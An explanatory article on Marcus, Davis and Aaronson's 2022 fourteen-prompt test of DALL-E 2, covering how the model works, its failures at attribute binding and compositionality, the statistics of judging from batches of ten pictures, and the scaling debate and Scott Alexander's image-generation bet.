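# Marcus, Davis and Aaronson's 2022 test of DALL-E 2

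## How DALL-E 2 turned a prompt into a picture, and what was in dispute in April 2022

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) is a short research note by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In April 2022 they gave fourteen deliberately difficult prompts to DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and reported where the pictures matched the words and where they did not. People remember this small, informal test because it came within weeks of DALL-E 2's release and described a weakness central to a larger argument about whether making such AI systems bigger would fix these failures or whether they needed a different design. That June the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected bigger systems to fix them, bet a reader that image generators would manage scenes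 of this general kind by 2025. He recounts the bet in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

### From prompt to picture

DALL-E 2 is a chain of neural networks. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) described it in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, where they called it unCLIP. One of their examples, "a red cube on top of a blue cube", helps show how the chain works.

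DALL-E 2 first passes the prompt to CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to score how well a text and an image match. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar lists. CLIP computes the matching score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (the "dot product"). The text encoder turns the cube prompt into a text embedding.

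A second network, the prior, takes the prompt and its text embedding and predicts an image embedding: the numbers that CLIP's image encoder would produce for a picture fitting the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues built two versions of the prior, and the better one was a diffusion model, meaning a model that produces its output by removing noise step by step. To train it, they took the image embedding z of a real captioned picture, added noise to get a spoiled version z′, and adjusted the network f to make this error small on average:

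‖f(z′, t, y) − z‖²

Here t is the number of noising steps and y is the caption. When DALL-E 2 generates a picture, the prior starts from pure noise, produces two candidate embeddings, and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding.

Like the prior, the decoder works by gradually removing noise, but it produces pixels instead of an embedding. It starts from a 64-by-64 square of noise and, guided by the image embedding, turns it into a small picture. Two more diffusion models, the upsamplers, enlarge this to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024. (The first DALL-E, from January 2021, produced images of only 256 by 256 pixels, as Platformer noted in *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*.) The upsamplers never receive the prompt, so if the small picture has the blue cube on top, they won't correct it.

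Ramesh and colleagues summarise the whole arrangement in one line of probability:

P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) P(z|y)

In this formula, x is the picture, y is the prompt and z is the CLIP image embedding of x. P(x|y) is the probability of getting that picture from that prompt. The prior models P(z|y), and the decoder models P(x|z, y). Because x determines z, the probability of the picture equals the joint probability of the picture and its embedding, which the chain rule splits into these two factors.

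The y in the decoder's term means that the prompt can reach the decoder directly as well as through the embedding. Ramesh and colleagues kept this direct route from GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, hoping it would capture aspects of language that CLIP misses, such as which properties belong to which objects. They found that it helped little.

Generating an image embedding first made DALL-E 2's pictures more varied. When human judges compared sets of pictures from DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, they picked DALL-E 2's as more diverse 70.5% of the time, but they picked its pictures as the better match for the caption only 45.3% of the time.

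### Where the colours get lost

For DALL-E 2 to draw a red cube on top of a blue cube, the image embedding has to record not only the objects and colors but also which color belongs to which cube, which researchers call attribute binding, and that the red cube is on top of the blue one.

CLIP's training does little to encourage either. During training, CLIP processes a large batch of pictures and captions, and it does well if each picture matches its own caption better than it matches the others. Most of the others describe something unrelated, such as a dog on a beach or a plate of noodles, so an embedding that records only "cubes, red, blue, stacked" is enough to pick out the right caption. Training would penalise leaving out which cube is on top only if the batch also included a blue cube on top of a red cube, and captions from the web rarely come in such pairs. In the extreme case, an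 encoder that just added up one list of numbers per word would give the two cube prompts the same total, because addition ignores order. CLIP's text encoder does process the words in sequence, but its training objective hardly rewards it for using the sequence.

OpenAI's researchers had reached a similar diagnosis before any outside critic. Ramesh and colleagues reported that DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at attaching properties to objects, particularly on the cube prompt. They hypothesized that the CLIP embedding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. They also ran a check that involved no prompt, encoding existing pictures with CLIP and having the decoder redraw them from the embeddings. The redrawn versions swapped colours between objects, and in one case did not reliably keep the objects' relative sizes. So at least part of the problem lay in what the embedding stored, or in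 what the decoder could recover from it.

Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledged that DALL-E 2 struggled to produce written text. Given the prompt "A sign that says deep learning", it drew signs with garbled lettering. They suggested that the embedding may not record spelling precisely, and added that splitting prompts into multi-letter chunks makes the problem worse by hiding the individual letters.

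GLIDE, another deep learning system from OpenAI, did better at binding than DALL-E 2 without using a CLIP embedding as an intermediate step. Some of DALL-E 2's trouble with binding therefore came from the decision to use that embedding, and other designs were available. Google's Imagen, which followed in May 2022, used a different text encoder called T5, as the programmer Simon Willison mentioned in his blog entry *Thursday, 23rd June 2022*.

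*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), published the same April, provided independent evidence about CLIP. Its test has 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score on an example if it scores the right caption higher than the wrong one for each picture, the image score if it scores the right picture higher than the wrong one for each caption, and the group score if it does both.

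| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

A model can get an image score below chance if it tends to favour one of the two pictures whichever caption it gets. Favouring the same picture for both captions always fails the example, while guessing at random passes a quarter of the time.

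CLIP's results also varied with the kind of swap. Its text score was 80.77% on 26 examples where the reordering changed the words themselves, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". It was 22.75% where the reordering moved only words for relations, such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions. A model that relies on which words are present and makes little use of their order would be expected to show roughly this pattern.

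Thrush and colleagues also tested two older models whose training penalised the wrong match they scored highest. If easy batches were the whole problem, this should have helped, but those models did no better. They had, however, learned from a tiny fraction of CLIP's data. Also, not every Winoground item tests word order alone. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites later findings that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning about the picture and text, and that 12.5% use unusual or nearly ungrammatical wording.

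For *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (October 2022), Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg wrote 17 prompts, each containing a word or phrase with two meanings, and generated 12 pictures from each prompt. DALL-E 2 drew both meanings in 80.3% of the pictures. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and the wooden bat in 11 of 12 pictures, and "A fan at a hot sports event" produced both a supporter and a cooling device in all 12.

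Properties of one object also spread to another. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. A prompt describing a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird at a construction site produced both the bird and the machine called a crane, though the prompt didn't contain the word. Rassin and colleagues took this as a sign that the model maps the prompt to a set of concepts before it draws anything. That fits the account of the CLIP embedding above, though they left open whether the text encoding or the image generation was at fault.

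Rassin and colleagues had chosen their prompts to make DALL-E 2 draw both meanings of an ambiguous word, so 80.3% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Changing "bat" to "fruit bat" removed the baseball bat. The much smaller DALL-E mini drew only the more common meaning, which is a difficulty for the view that size alone would help. Rassin and colleagues suspected, however, that the smaller model looked better only because it followed prompts less faithfully.

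### The argument over scaling

Everyone in the dispute, then, could agree that DALL-E 2 mixed up its cubes. They disagreed about what the mistake implied.

Marcus used the word "compositionality" for what was missing. A language is compositional if the meaning of a whole phrase comes from the meanings of its parts and the way the phrase combines them. "A horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" have the same parts but mean different things. Marcus and colleagues call this compositionality in the "Fregean sense", after the logician Gottlob Frege.

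Marcus had started the argument on 10 March 2022, a few weeks before DALL-E 2 appeared, with an essay in the magazine Nautilus called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued against the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models trained on more data will overcome present failures without a new kind of design. The best support for that view was a set of "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published in 2020, which showed that language models improved steadily as they grew.

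Marcus replied that the scaling laws described how well a model predicts the next word, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. He also argued that they were regularities people had observed for a while, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. He pointed to recent results in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules for operating on them.

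The essay argues largely in terms of symbols. Some months later, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus explained that by the wall he had meant, above all, compositionality. He traced the complaint to a critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn some 35 years earlier.

According to Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted 45 minutes after announcing DALL-E 2 that AGI was going to be "wild". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Prafulla Dhariwal, one of the DALL-E 2 researchers, told *MIT Technology Review* that models connecting vision and language were a crucial step towards it. The dispute over how DALL-E 2 handled coloured cubes was therefore also about whether OpenAI's general approach could reach its stated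 goal.

Marcus argued that it could not, because these systems take in a phrase as a string of words and have no step that works out its grammatical structure, the tree in which "red" is attached to one "cube" and "blue" to the other. He thought it wishful to expect such a system to be fully sensitive to structure.

The researcher Felix Hill, writing about the first DALL-E, had taken nearly the opposite view. He argued that language is not like mathematics, and that the models that handle it best learn background knowledge from data and let it affect processing at every level. He thought building in strict modules did harm, but he acknowledged that the first DALL-E had more trouble with a stack of coloured cubes than with a hedgehog made of lettuce.

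The evidence of April 2022 did not settle this. Thrush and colleagues found that, among most of the models they tested, those trained on more pictures tended to have higher Winoground scores, with a correlation of 0.84 for the text score. But they had excluded CLIP and a model called FLAVA as outliers. CLIP had trained on 400 million captioned pictures and got a lower text score than a model called VinVL, which had trained on under two million. The results therefore offered some support both to believers in scaling, who could cite the trend, and to Marcus, who could cite CLIP. If CLIP's matching objective was the main cause of the problem, a better text encoder might fix it without grammar trees, a possibility that neither side's slogan covered very well.

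### The three authors and how they got access

Marcus and Davis, both at New York University, had been running tests like this for years. They co-wrote the book *Rebooting AI* (2019) and published a similar set of trick questions for GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, in 2020. Davis keeps a list of such tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, which begins with Google Translate in 2016 and runs to image generators in July 2025. He also wrote a poem, *DALL-E 2*, in which he praises the program's stylistic range, complains that it misses "the function of semantic compositionality", and ends by admitting that he cannot explain its mesmerising images.

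Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, came from quantum computing and was less skeptical than Marcus and Davis. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Archive for June, 2022* that, in a round of emails about GPT-3, Marcus and Davis were more impressed by the system's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. He said that nobody knew whether scaling would lead to machines that outthink people.

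He does not seem to have used his blog to argue for the note's conclusions. His posts in *Archive for April, 2022* do not mention the DALL-E 2 test, but they include a related joke. He asked GPT-3 for an essay proving that an AI trained only on the form of language can never learn meaning, and posted the fluent result.

In mid-June, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. He wrote that GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 had "recalibrated" his sense of what the world was going to look like, and that although they clearly were not AGI, they made worrying about AGI seem prudent. People who treat the note as Marcus's alone overlook that DALL-E 2 had moved Aaronson, who co-wrote it, towards taking AGI more seriously.

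The test also depended on Aaronson's access to DALL-E 2, which he shared. Marcus had none of his own. In June 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he wrote that he had publicly asked Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for access and got no answer. Marcus and Davis didn't want to impose on Aaronson, so they stopped at fourteen prompts. Marcus granted that such a limited test could yield at best "a pretty good hunch", and that no single example was certain to hold up in a system whose output varies from one run to the next.

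## The fourteen prompts and what the note concluded from them

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson ran their prompts through DALL-E 2 at its default settings and judged all ten pictures it produced for each. Their test therefore differed from most of what people had seen of the program. *Playing with DALL·E 2*, by another early user, also describes batches of ten and warns that the amazing pictures in circulation involved some cherry-picking.

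Marcus, Davis and Aaronson aimed their prompts at weaknesses they suspected in DALL-E 2. They also checked three ideas with a Google image search, then dropped two and changed the third. This check matters because if the web already has many pictures of a scene, a good result may show only that the scene was in the program's training data.

DALL-E 2's content filter blocked one prompt, about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, presumably because it contained the word "war". The authors then described the game without naming it.

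The table gives thirteen of the fourteen prompts in shortened form, with what each one demands of a picture.

| Prompt (shortened) | What the picture has to get right |
|---|---|
| A red basketball with flowers on it, in front of a blue one with a similar pattern | Each ball's colour, their positions, and what "one" and "similar" refer to |
| A donkey and an octopus hold opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumps over it | Several relations at once |
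| An old man talking to his parents | The parents' age, which the prompt leaves unstated |
| A couple in evening wear, caught in a downpour with no umbrellas | Negation |
| A man in the shadow of a maple tree, late on a January afternoon in New England | The season, the light and the man's position |
| A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring | Number and arrangement |
| A tomato on a pumpkin on a kitchen stool, with a fork in the pumpkin, seen from above | Stacked relations and viewpoint |
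| Wild turkeys in a garden, seen from indoors through a screen door | Viewpoint, with the door in between |
| An elephant behind a tree, its trunk showing on one side and its back legs on the other | How one object hides part of another |
| Abraham Lincoln, barefoot, touches his toes while George Washington, in boots, does chin-ups | Which man has which activity and footwear |
| Supreme Court justices play baseball against the FBI, with the FBI at bat | Which side has which role |
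| Milk in a shop refrigerator: pints on the top shelf, quarts in the middle, gallons at the bottom | Relative size, matched to position |
| Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter | Two sizes, each the reverse of normal |

### Four prompts up close

The basketball prompt looks similar to OpenAI's own prompt about red and blue cubes, since both need two colours on two objects of the same kind. Its language is also harder, because "one" stands for "basketball" and "a similar pattern" refers back to the flowers on the first ball. Linguists call this kind of backward reference anaphora. In his essay that May, Marcus used this prompt as his example of how complex sentences, and words like "similar", could make DALL-E 2 fail.

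The prompt about the donkey and the octopus is difficult because many things have to be right at once. The donkey must hold the rope in its mouth, the octopus must have the other end, and the cat must be in mid-jump above the rope. Suppose a scene has five such requirements and a program meets each of them 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five will be right in only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the pictures. At 50% each, all five will be right in about 3%. A program that is fairly good at every part of a long prompt can therefore still fail at the whole, and the failure doesn't show which part caused it. The content filter made this worse by ruling out "tug-of-war", so the authors had to spell out the arrangement that the word would have conveyed.

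The prompt about an old man and his parents requires hardly any grammar. A picture of an old man chatting with two people in their thirties would contain everything the prompt mentions but still be wrong, because parents are older than their children. Most pictures of "parents" on the web presumably show fairly young adults, so a program that relies on what usually goes with a word will tend to make the parents too young. That would be a failure of common sense, which better attribute binding alone would not fix.

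The prompt about a couple in the rain tests negation. DALL-E 2 is likely to draw umbrellas by mistake because the phrase "no umbrellas" contains the word and because pictures of heavy rain often include them. Even so, in three near-identical runs of ten pictures, it left them out 6, 5 and 2 times.

Chance could easily have produced the spread in those three numbers. Together the runs gave 13 correct pictures out of 30, or 43%. If the true rate was the same in all three runs, counts at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time, according to a chi-squared test. Someone who had seen only one run might have reported that DALL-E 2 usually handles "no umbrellas" or that it usually fails, depending on whether they saw the first run or the last.

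### Five out of fourteen

Five of the 14 prompts produced at least one picture out of ten that fully satisfied the authors, but no prompt produced ten that did.

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson did not list the five prompts, so readers have to work them out from the comments on each one. The couple without umbrellas clearly belongs among them. Whether the pear, the tomato and pumpkin, and the turkeys count depends on how strictly one reads both the prompt and the comment, so a different judge could change the total by as many as three out of fourteen.

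Whether the ninth example, the man under the maple tree, succeeds depends on what the judge is looking for. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson counted it as a success for common sense, and it may deserve that mark as a test of whether DALL-E 2 can work out what a January afternoon in New England looks like. But none of the ten pictures puts the man in the tree's shadow, which is the one spatial relation the prompt states, so all ten fail to match the prompt.

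Even the good mark is open to question. Marcus, who trained as a cognitive psychologist, wrote in the same May essay that any single piece of data can probably be explained in more than one way, and that the duller explanation is often correct. He was arguing against enthusiasts, but his point also applies to this result. A program that had only learned which pictures go with the words "January" and "New England" would produce a wintry scene without reasoning about seasons.

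### What "at least one of ten" measures

The two halves of the headline result use very different standards. Suppose each picture for a given prompt has the same probability p of being right, independently of the rest. All ten are wrong with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and the chance that all ten are right is p¹⁰.

| Per-image success rate | At least one of ten right | All ten right |
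|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 40% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

A program that gets a prompt right only 10% of the time will usually produce at least one correct picture in ten, which is enough to pass under the first rule. The second rule requires all ten to be correct, so even a program that is right 90% of the time will usually fail. An even chance of passing takes a success rate of about 7% under the first rule and about 93% under the second. For a prompt with a rate between these, the most likely outcome is that some pictures are right but not all, which is what Marcus, Davis and Aaronson reported for their five successes.

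The umbrella prompt falls well within that range. At a rate of 43%, DALL-E 2 would produce at least one good picture in more than 99% of batches and ten good ones in about one batch in 4,000.

Ten wrong pictures out of ten don't establish that a program cannot draw a scene. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a program with that rate would fail all ten times about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and 5% is the usual cut-off for calling a result too unlikely to be chance. A user who asked for thirty or forty pictures per prompt might well have got a correct one for some of the nine prompts that failed.

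Researchers who test AI systems now have separate names for the two rules. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Its designers reasoned that one success is enough when something can check the answers, as software tests check code, but that a customer-service agent has to be right consistently. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves that, as k grows, pass@k comes to measure only how many tasks have a nonzero chance of success.

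### What the authors concluded

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson praised the quality of DALL-E 2's pictures and its command of artistic styles, and they stressed that their prompts were much harder than the ones people had been showing off. In *Don't Ride This Bike!*, Marcus and Davis (2024) recalled that the program had seemed able to draw any subject, from any viewpoint, in any style.

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson doubted how well DALL-E 2 connected the words to the picture. They saw problems with common sense, anaphora, relations, negation, number and especially compositionality. The evidence for these problems is uneven. Several prompts tested relations, but the evidence on negation comes mainly from the umbrella pictures, where DALL-E 2 succeeded in 13 of 30, which suggests it was unreliable at negation rather than incapable of it.

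Marcus, Davis and Aaronson held that how much unreliability matters depends on the use. An artist can look through ten pictures and keep the best, so one success in ten may be enough. A safety-critical system has no one to pick out the good answer, and one bad answer may do the damage, so it needs a stricter standard than even ten successes in ten.

Davis made the same point more bluntly in an email that Marcus quoted in May. He wrote that getting what you want by playing with prompts for long enough matters for some systems with a person in the loop, but "it won't cut the mustard for reliable AI."

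This distinction explains how people could disagree so sharply about the same pictures. OpenAI had built DALL-E 2 to make pictures for people to choose from, so the distinction does not show that the program failed at its job. The stricter standard matters when someone treats the program as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, as OpenAI's leaders had done.

### How far fourteen prompts can go

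The sample was small. If the fourteen prompts had been drawn at random from a larger collection of hard prompts, 5 passes would be compatible with a true pass rate between 13% and 65%.

Generating more pictures for the same prompts would have helped less than one might expect. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. With M prompts and N attempts at each, the variance of the average is

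(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)/N]) / M

Here ρ is the true success rate on a prompt, τ² measures how much that rate varies from prompt to prompt, and E means the average over prompts. Raising N shrinks only the second term. If DALL-E 2 had a 50% success rate on a third of all hard prompts and no chance on the rest, the first term would be almost seven times as large as the second with ten pictures per prompt. Most of the uncertainty would come from which prompts the authors picked, and only adding prompts would reduce that part.

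Marcus, Davis and Aaronson did not pick the prompts at random, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The 36% pass rate therefore does not estimate how often DALL-E 2 succeeded for ordinary users, or even on hard prompts in general.

The linguist and AI researcher Samuel Bowman had made a more radical version of this complaint in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Some researchers build test sets by searching for items that a particular system gets wrong. Bowman argued that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, because anyone can construct a test on which an imperfect system scores zero.

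Bowman's objection applies only partly to the fourteen prompts. The authors guessed in advance where DALL-E 2 would struggle, and they reported the prompts on which it did well along with the others. Their guesses were wrong for five prompts, at least by the lenient rule. Bowman also complained that studies of a model's weaknesses tend to come out years late; in one sample of conference papers, the median delay was nearly three years. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tested DALL-E 2 within weeks of its release.

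The judging was a weaker point, because the people who wrote the prompts also decided which pictures satisfied them, and two of the three had spent years criticising systems of this type. The involvement of Aaronson, the least sceptical of the three, gives some protection against bias, but independent judges who did not know the purpose of the test would have made the borderline calls more trustworthy.

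Marcus, Davis and Aaronson also had no human results for comparison. A person asked to illustrate the maple-tree prompt might forget the shadow, and two careful people might disagree about what makes one floral pattern "similar" to another. Bowman noted that on many language tests, a large share of the disagreements between human annotators reflect subjective judgement rather than clear errors. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to DALL-E 2 without knowing how often human illustrators would satisfy the same judges.

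Nobody outside OpenAI knew what pictures DALL-E 2 had learned from. The successes are harder to interpret than the failures, because an image search cannot rule out that a scene was in the training data.

Perhaps the fairest way to treat the fourteen prompts is as scientific probes of a hypothesis about how language works. The psychologist Steven Pinker took this view of Marcus and Davis's similar tests of GPT-3, in a debate that Aaronson hosted on his blog that June, and did not see the tests as benchmarks on which the two men had to rest their case. A few clear cases are enough to show that a weakness exists, but measuring how common it is takes a benchmark with many more prompts and a rule for choosing them.

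Marcus, Davis and Aaronson were modest about their findings. They put "very preliminary" in the title, and Davis files the work under informal experiments. They did not claim that later models would be unable to fix the failures, and their method could not have supported that claim. Bowman describes a case that shows the danger of assuming it. In 2017, researchers added misleading sentences to a reading test, and the best system they studied scored 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same material, yet papers kept citing the old result as a fact about current AI. Marcus and Davis wrote that by October 2022 DALL-E 2 itself already confused relations and properties less often.

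### A user who wanted it to succeed

*What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an independent report from the same spring, avoids one objection to the fourteen prompts, which is that Marcus, Davis and Aaronson were looking for failures. Swimmer963, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, wrote it after spending probably dozens of hours with DALL-E 2, hoping to illustrate works of fiction.

Much of the note is praise for DALL-E 2, which excelled at animals, food, jewellery and artistic styles. When a prompt only listed eight things that might be found in a study, such as a desk, a lamp and a rug, the system consistently drew at least seven of them and arranged them sensibly in a room, although the prompt had not mentioned a room.

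DALL-E 2 could draw one character with a list of traits, but with two characters it mixed the traits up. It even blended Captain America with Iron Man, though it could draw each of them alone. Swimmer963 suggested that the program behaved as if it had "two characters" and a separate list of traits, which it assigned mostly at random.

That guess explains some successes as well as the failures. If two people differ in only one trait, such as red hair and blue hair, a random assignment always gives a correct picture, because either person can have either colour. With two differing traits, half of the assignments are right, and with three, a quarter are.

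In the prompt, Lincoln and Washington differ in identity, activity and footwear. A program that drew everything else perfectly but shuffled those traits between them at random would be right in a quarter of its pictures, and would produce at least one correct picture in 94% of batches of ten. Under the best-of-ten rule, a pass on a prompt like this is therefore very weak evidence that a program can bind attributes to objects. The share of correct pictures would be much more informative.

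Swimmer963 also tried repeatedly to rescue prompts that had failed, which Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had little opportunity to do. One was for a picture of two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York through a spyglass. Half an hour of attempts produced either the city and the ship or the dogs with their uniforms and spyglasses, but never the whole scene. A batch of ten pictures took about 20 seconds, so there was time for dozens of batches. This is stronger evidence of a very low success rate than ten pictures would be, although Swimmer963 did not report the number of attempts.

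Other failures suggest that DALL-E 2 tends to produce familiar images. A request for a dress made of Kermit the Frog toys kept producing a Kermit toy wearing a dress. In another half hour of attempts, DALL-E 2 never quite produced a woman whose eyes, and nothing else, were full of stars. When Swimmer963 selected the computer in a finished picture of a room and asked for it to levitate, the program made a fan and a box levitate instead.

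## The scaling side's reply and the bet of June 2022

Alexander looked at lists of failures Marcus had published earlier to judge whether DALL-E 2's successors would repeat its mistakes. OpenAI had released newer models since those lists appeared, so anyone with access could check whether the newer models still failed in the same ways.

Alexander retested two of those lists in *My Bet*. Marcus had published the first in January 2020, a list of easy questions that the text generator GPT-2 got wrong. When a prompt added one trophy to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, including the trophy and Mykonos prompts.

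The range reflects disagreement about how to interpret some prompts. The newer model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but Marcus had wanted "English". Alexander thought Spanish was a sensible guess, because Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask about a Trenton native's first language, the model answered English.

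The second list came from an August 2020 article by Marcus and Davis about the original GPT-3. Alexander retested six of its failures and gave the newer model 4.5 out of six. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers. In the newer model's answer, he still wore a bathing suit to court, but the answer added that this would not normally be appropriate. Alexander also tried a similar prompt alongside each original, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

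From this record he predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a "DALL-E-3", much bigger but otherwise basically the same, that would solve DALL-E 2's problems. He allowed that Marcus might be right that these systems lack something essential, but argued that none of the listed failures showed it, since each disappeared with the next model. The pattern continued for text. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a later LessWrong post, reports that GPT-4 could solve most of 15 problems that had defeated GPT-3.

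### What a retest can show

Marcus agreed that the newer models were more likely to get any given question right. But he and Davis had meant their questions as samples of general weaknesses, such as poor physical reasoning or losing track of objects. If a new model still fails fresh questions of the same kind, its correct answers to the old ones are little evidence that those weaknesses are gone.

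Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only questions that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new model had started getting wrong. Suppose two models each answer any question correctly half the time. If the new model is tested only on the questions that the old one failed, it will answer about half of them correctly, which looks like a rise from 0% to 50% even though the models are equally good. Davis reran the full set of questions from the 2020 article and found only a modest improvement, with some backsliding.

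This weakens Alexander's second count more than his first, because Marcus himself accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. The bet depended on OpenAI giving them unrestricted access to the model, which it had not yet released, and on GPT-4 being basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He had claimed that particular flaws would go away, not that a flawless model was coming.

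Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly about where the improvement would stop. Alexander pointed out that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. If models improve with size and are still a thousand times smaller than a brain, their present mistakes do not show that the approach will stall. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and Alexander suggested that the ability to model the world comes in degrees. One child is weak evidence, and Alexander described himself as close to 50-50 on the underlying theory.

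He ended with five forecasts. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answered each of them.

| Forecast (shortened) | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Basically agreed |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Thought the wording too vague |
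| The first AGI descends in some important way from GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 90% | Thought "descendant" too loose |
| It also needs no paradigm shift centred on adding symbolic systems by hand | 66% | 20% |
| It needs no further paradigm shift at all, beyond such things as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | 10% |

Marcus said he was "on" for betting on the last two. He also complained that Alexander had described him as claiming proof, when he had called the failures evidence. Aaronson had urged him to name tasks that a future "GPT-10" would still do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus chose reading whole novels and watching whole films, answering open-ended questions about the characters' motives, and saying when to laugh. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a merely bigger GPT-3 could do that. Alexander compared their numbers in an open thread, which Scene Wiki's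 *Gary Marcus* reproduces, and ended the exchange there without agreeing on any stakes.

### The bet with Vitor

The bet that went ahead was between Alexander and Vitor, a commenter on his blog. Marcus was not part of it, and it used none of the fourteen prompts. Vitor had written that DALL-E 2's mistakes showed that it lacked an "actual internal world model", and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had made no such forecast in their note.

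Alexander reprinted the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He would choose the best image generator available on 1 June 2025, and it would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. He would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one picture that was right "in every particular". The loser would pay $100. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had written in support of the scaling hypothesis, would settle any disagreement between the two.

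Each prompt named a scene and a style:

| Scene | Style |
|---|---|
| A woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, the raven with a key in its mouth | Stained glass picture |
| A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat | Oil painting |
| A child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | Digital art picture |
| An astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick | 3D render |
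| A farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Pixel art |

Most of the scenes give a detail to an unlikely person or animal. DALL-E 2 tended to move the detail to a likelier one, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox.

The best-of-ten rule made the bet easier to win than it sounds, because a program that draws each scene correctly only 7% of the time has an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. The terms also allowed any kind of image generator, so a win could not by itself show that size, rather than a change of design, had solved the problem.

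### Three years of gradings

| Model | Graded | Judge | Passed | Which prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | June 2022 | Alexander | 0/5 | None |
| Imagen | September 2022 | Alexander | 3/5 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| Imagen | September 2022 | Ten raters | 1/5 | Cat |
| DALL-E 3 | January 2024 | Five raters | 2/5 | Cat (9 of 10 pictures), farmer (2 of 10) |
| Midjourney | January 2024 | Five raters | 0/5 | None (0 of 50 pictures) |
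| Imagen 3 | Late 2024 | Alexander | 3/5 | Cat, llama, farmer |
| Imagen 3 | Late 2024 | A forum user | 4/5 | All but the raven |
| GPT-4o | June 2025 | Alexander and Gwern | 5/5 | All |

Alexander declared victory on Astral Codex Ten in September 2022, after a Google employee ran the prompts through Imagen. Google did not allow Imagen to depict people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, arguing that the substitution had made that prompt harder. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, failing its farmer for standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

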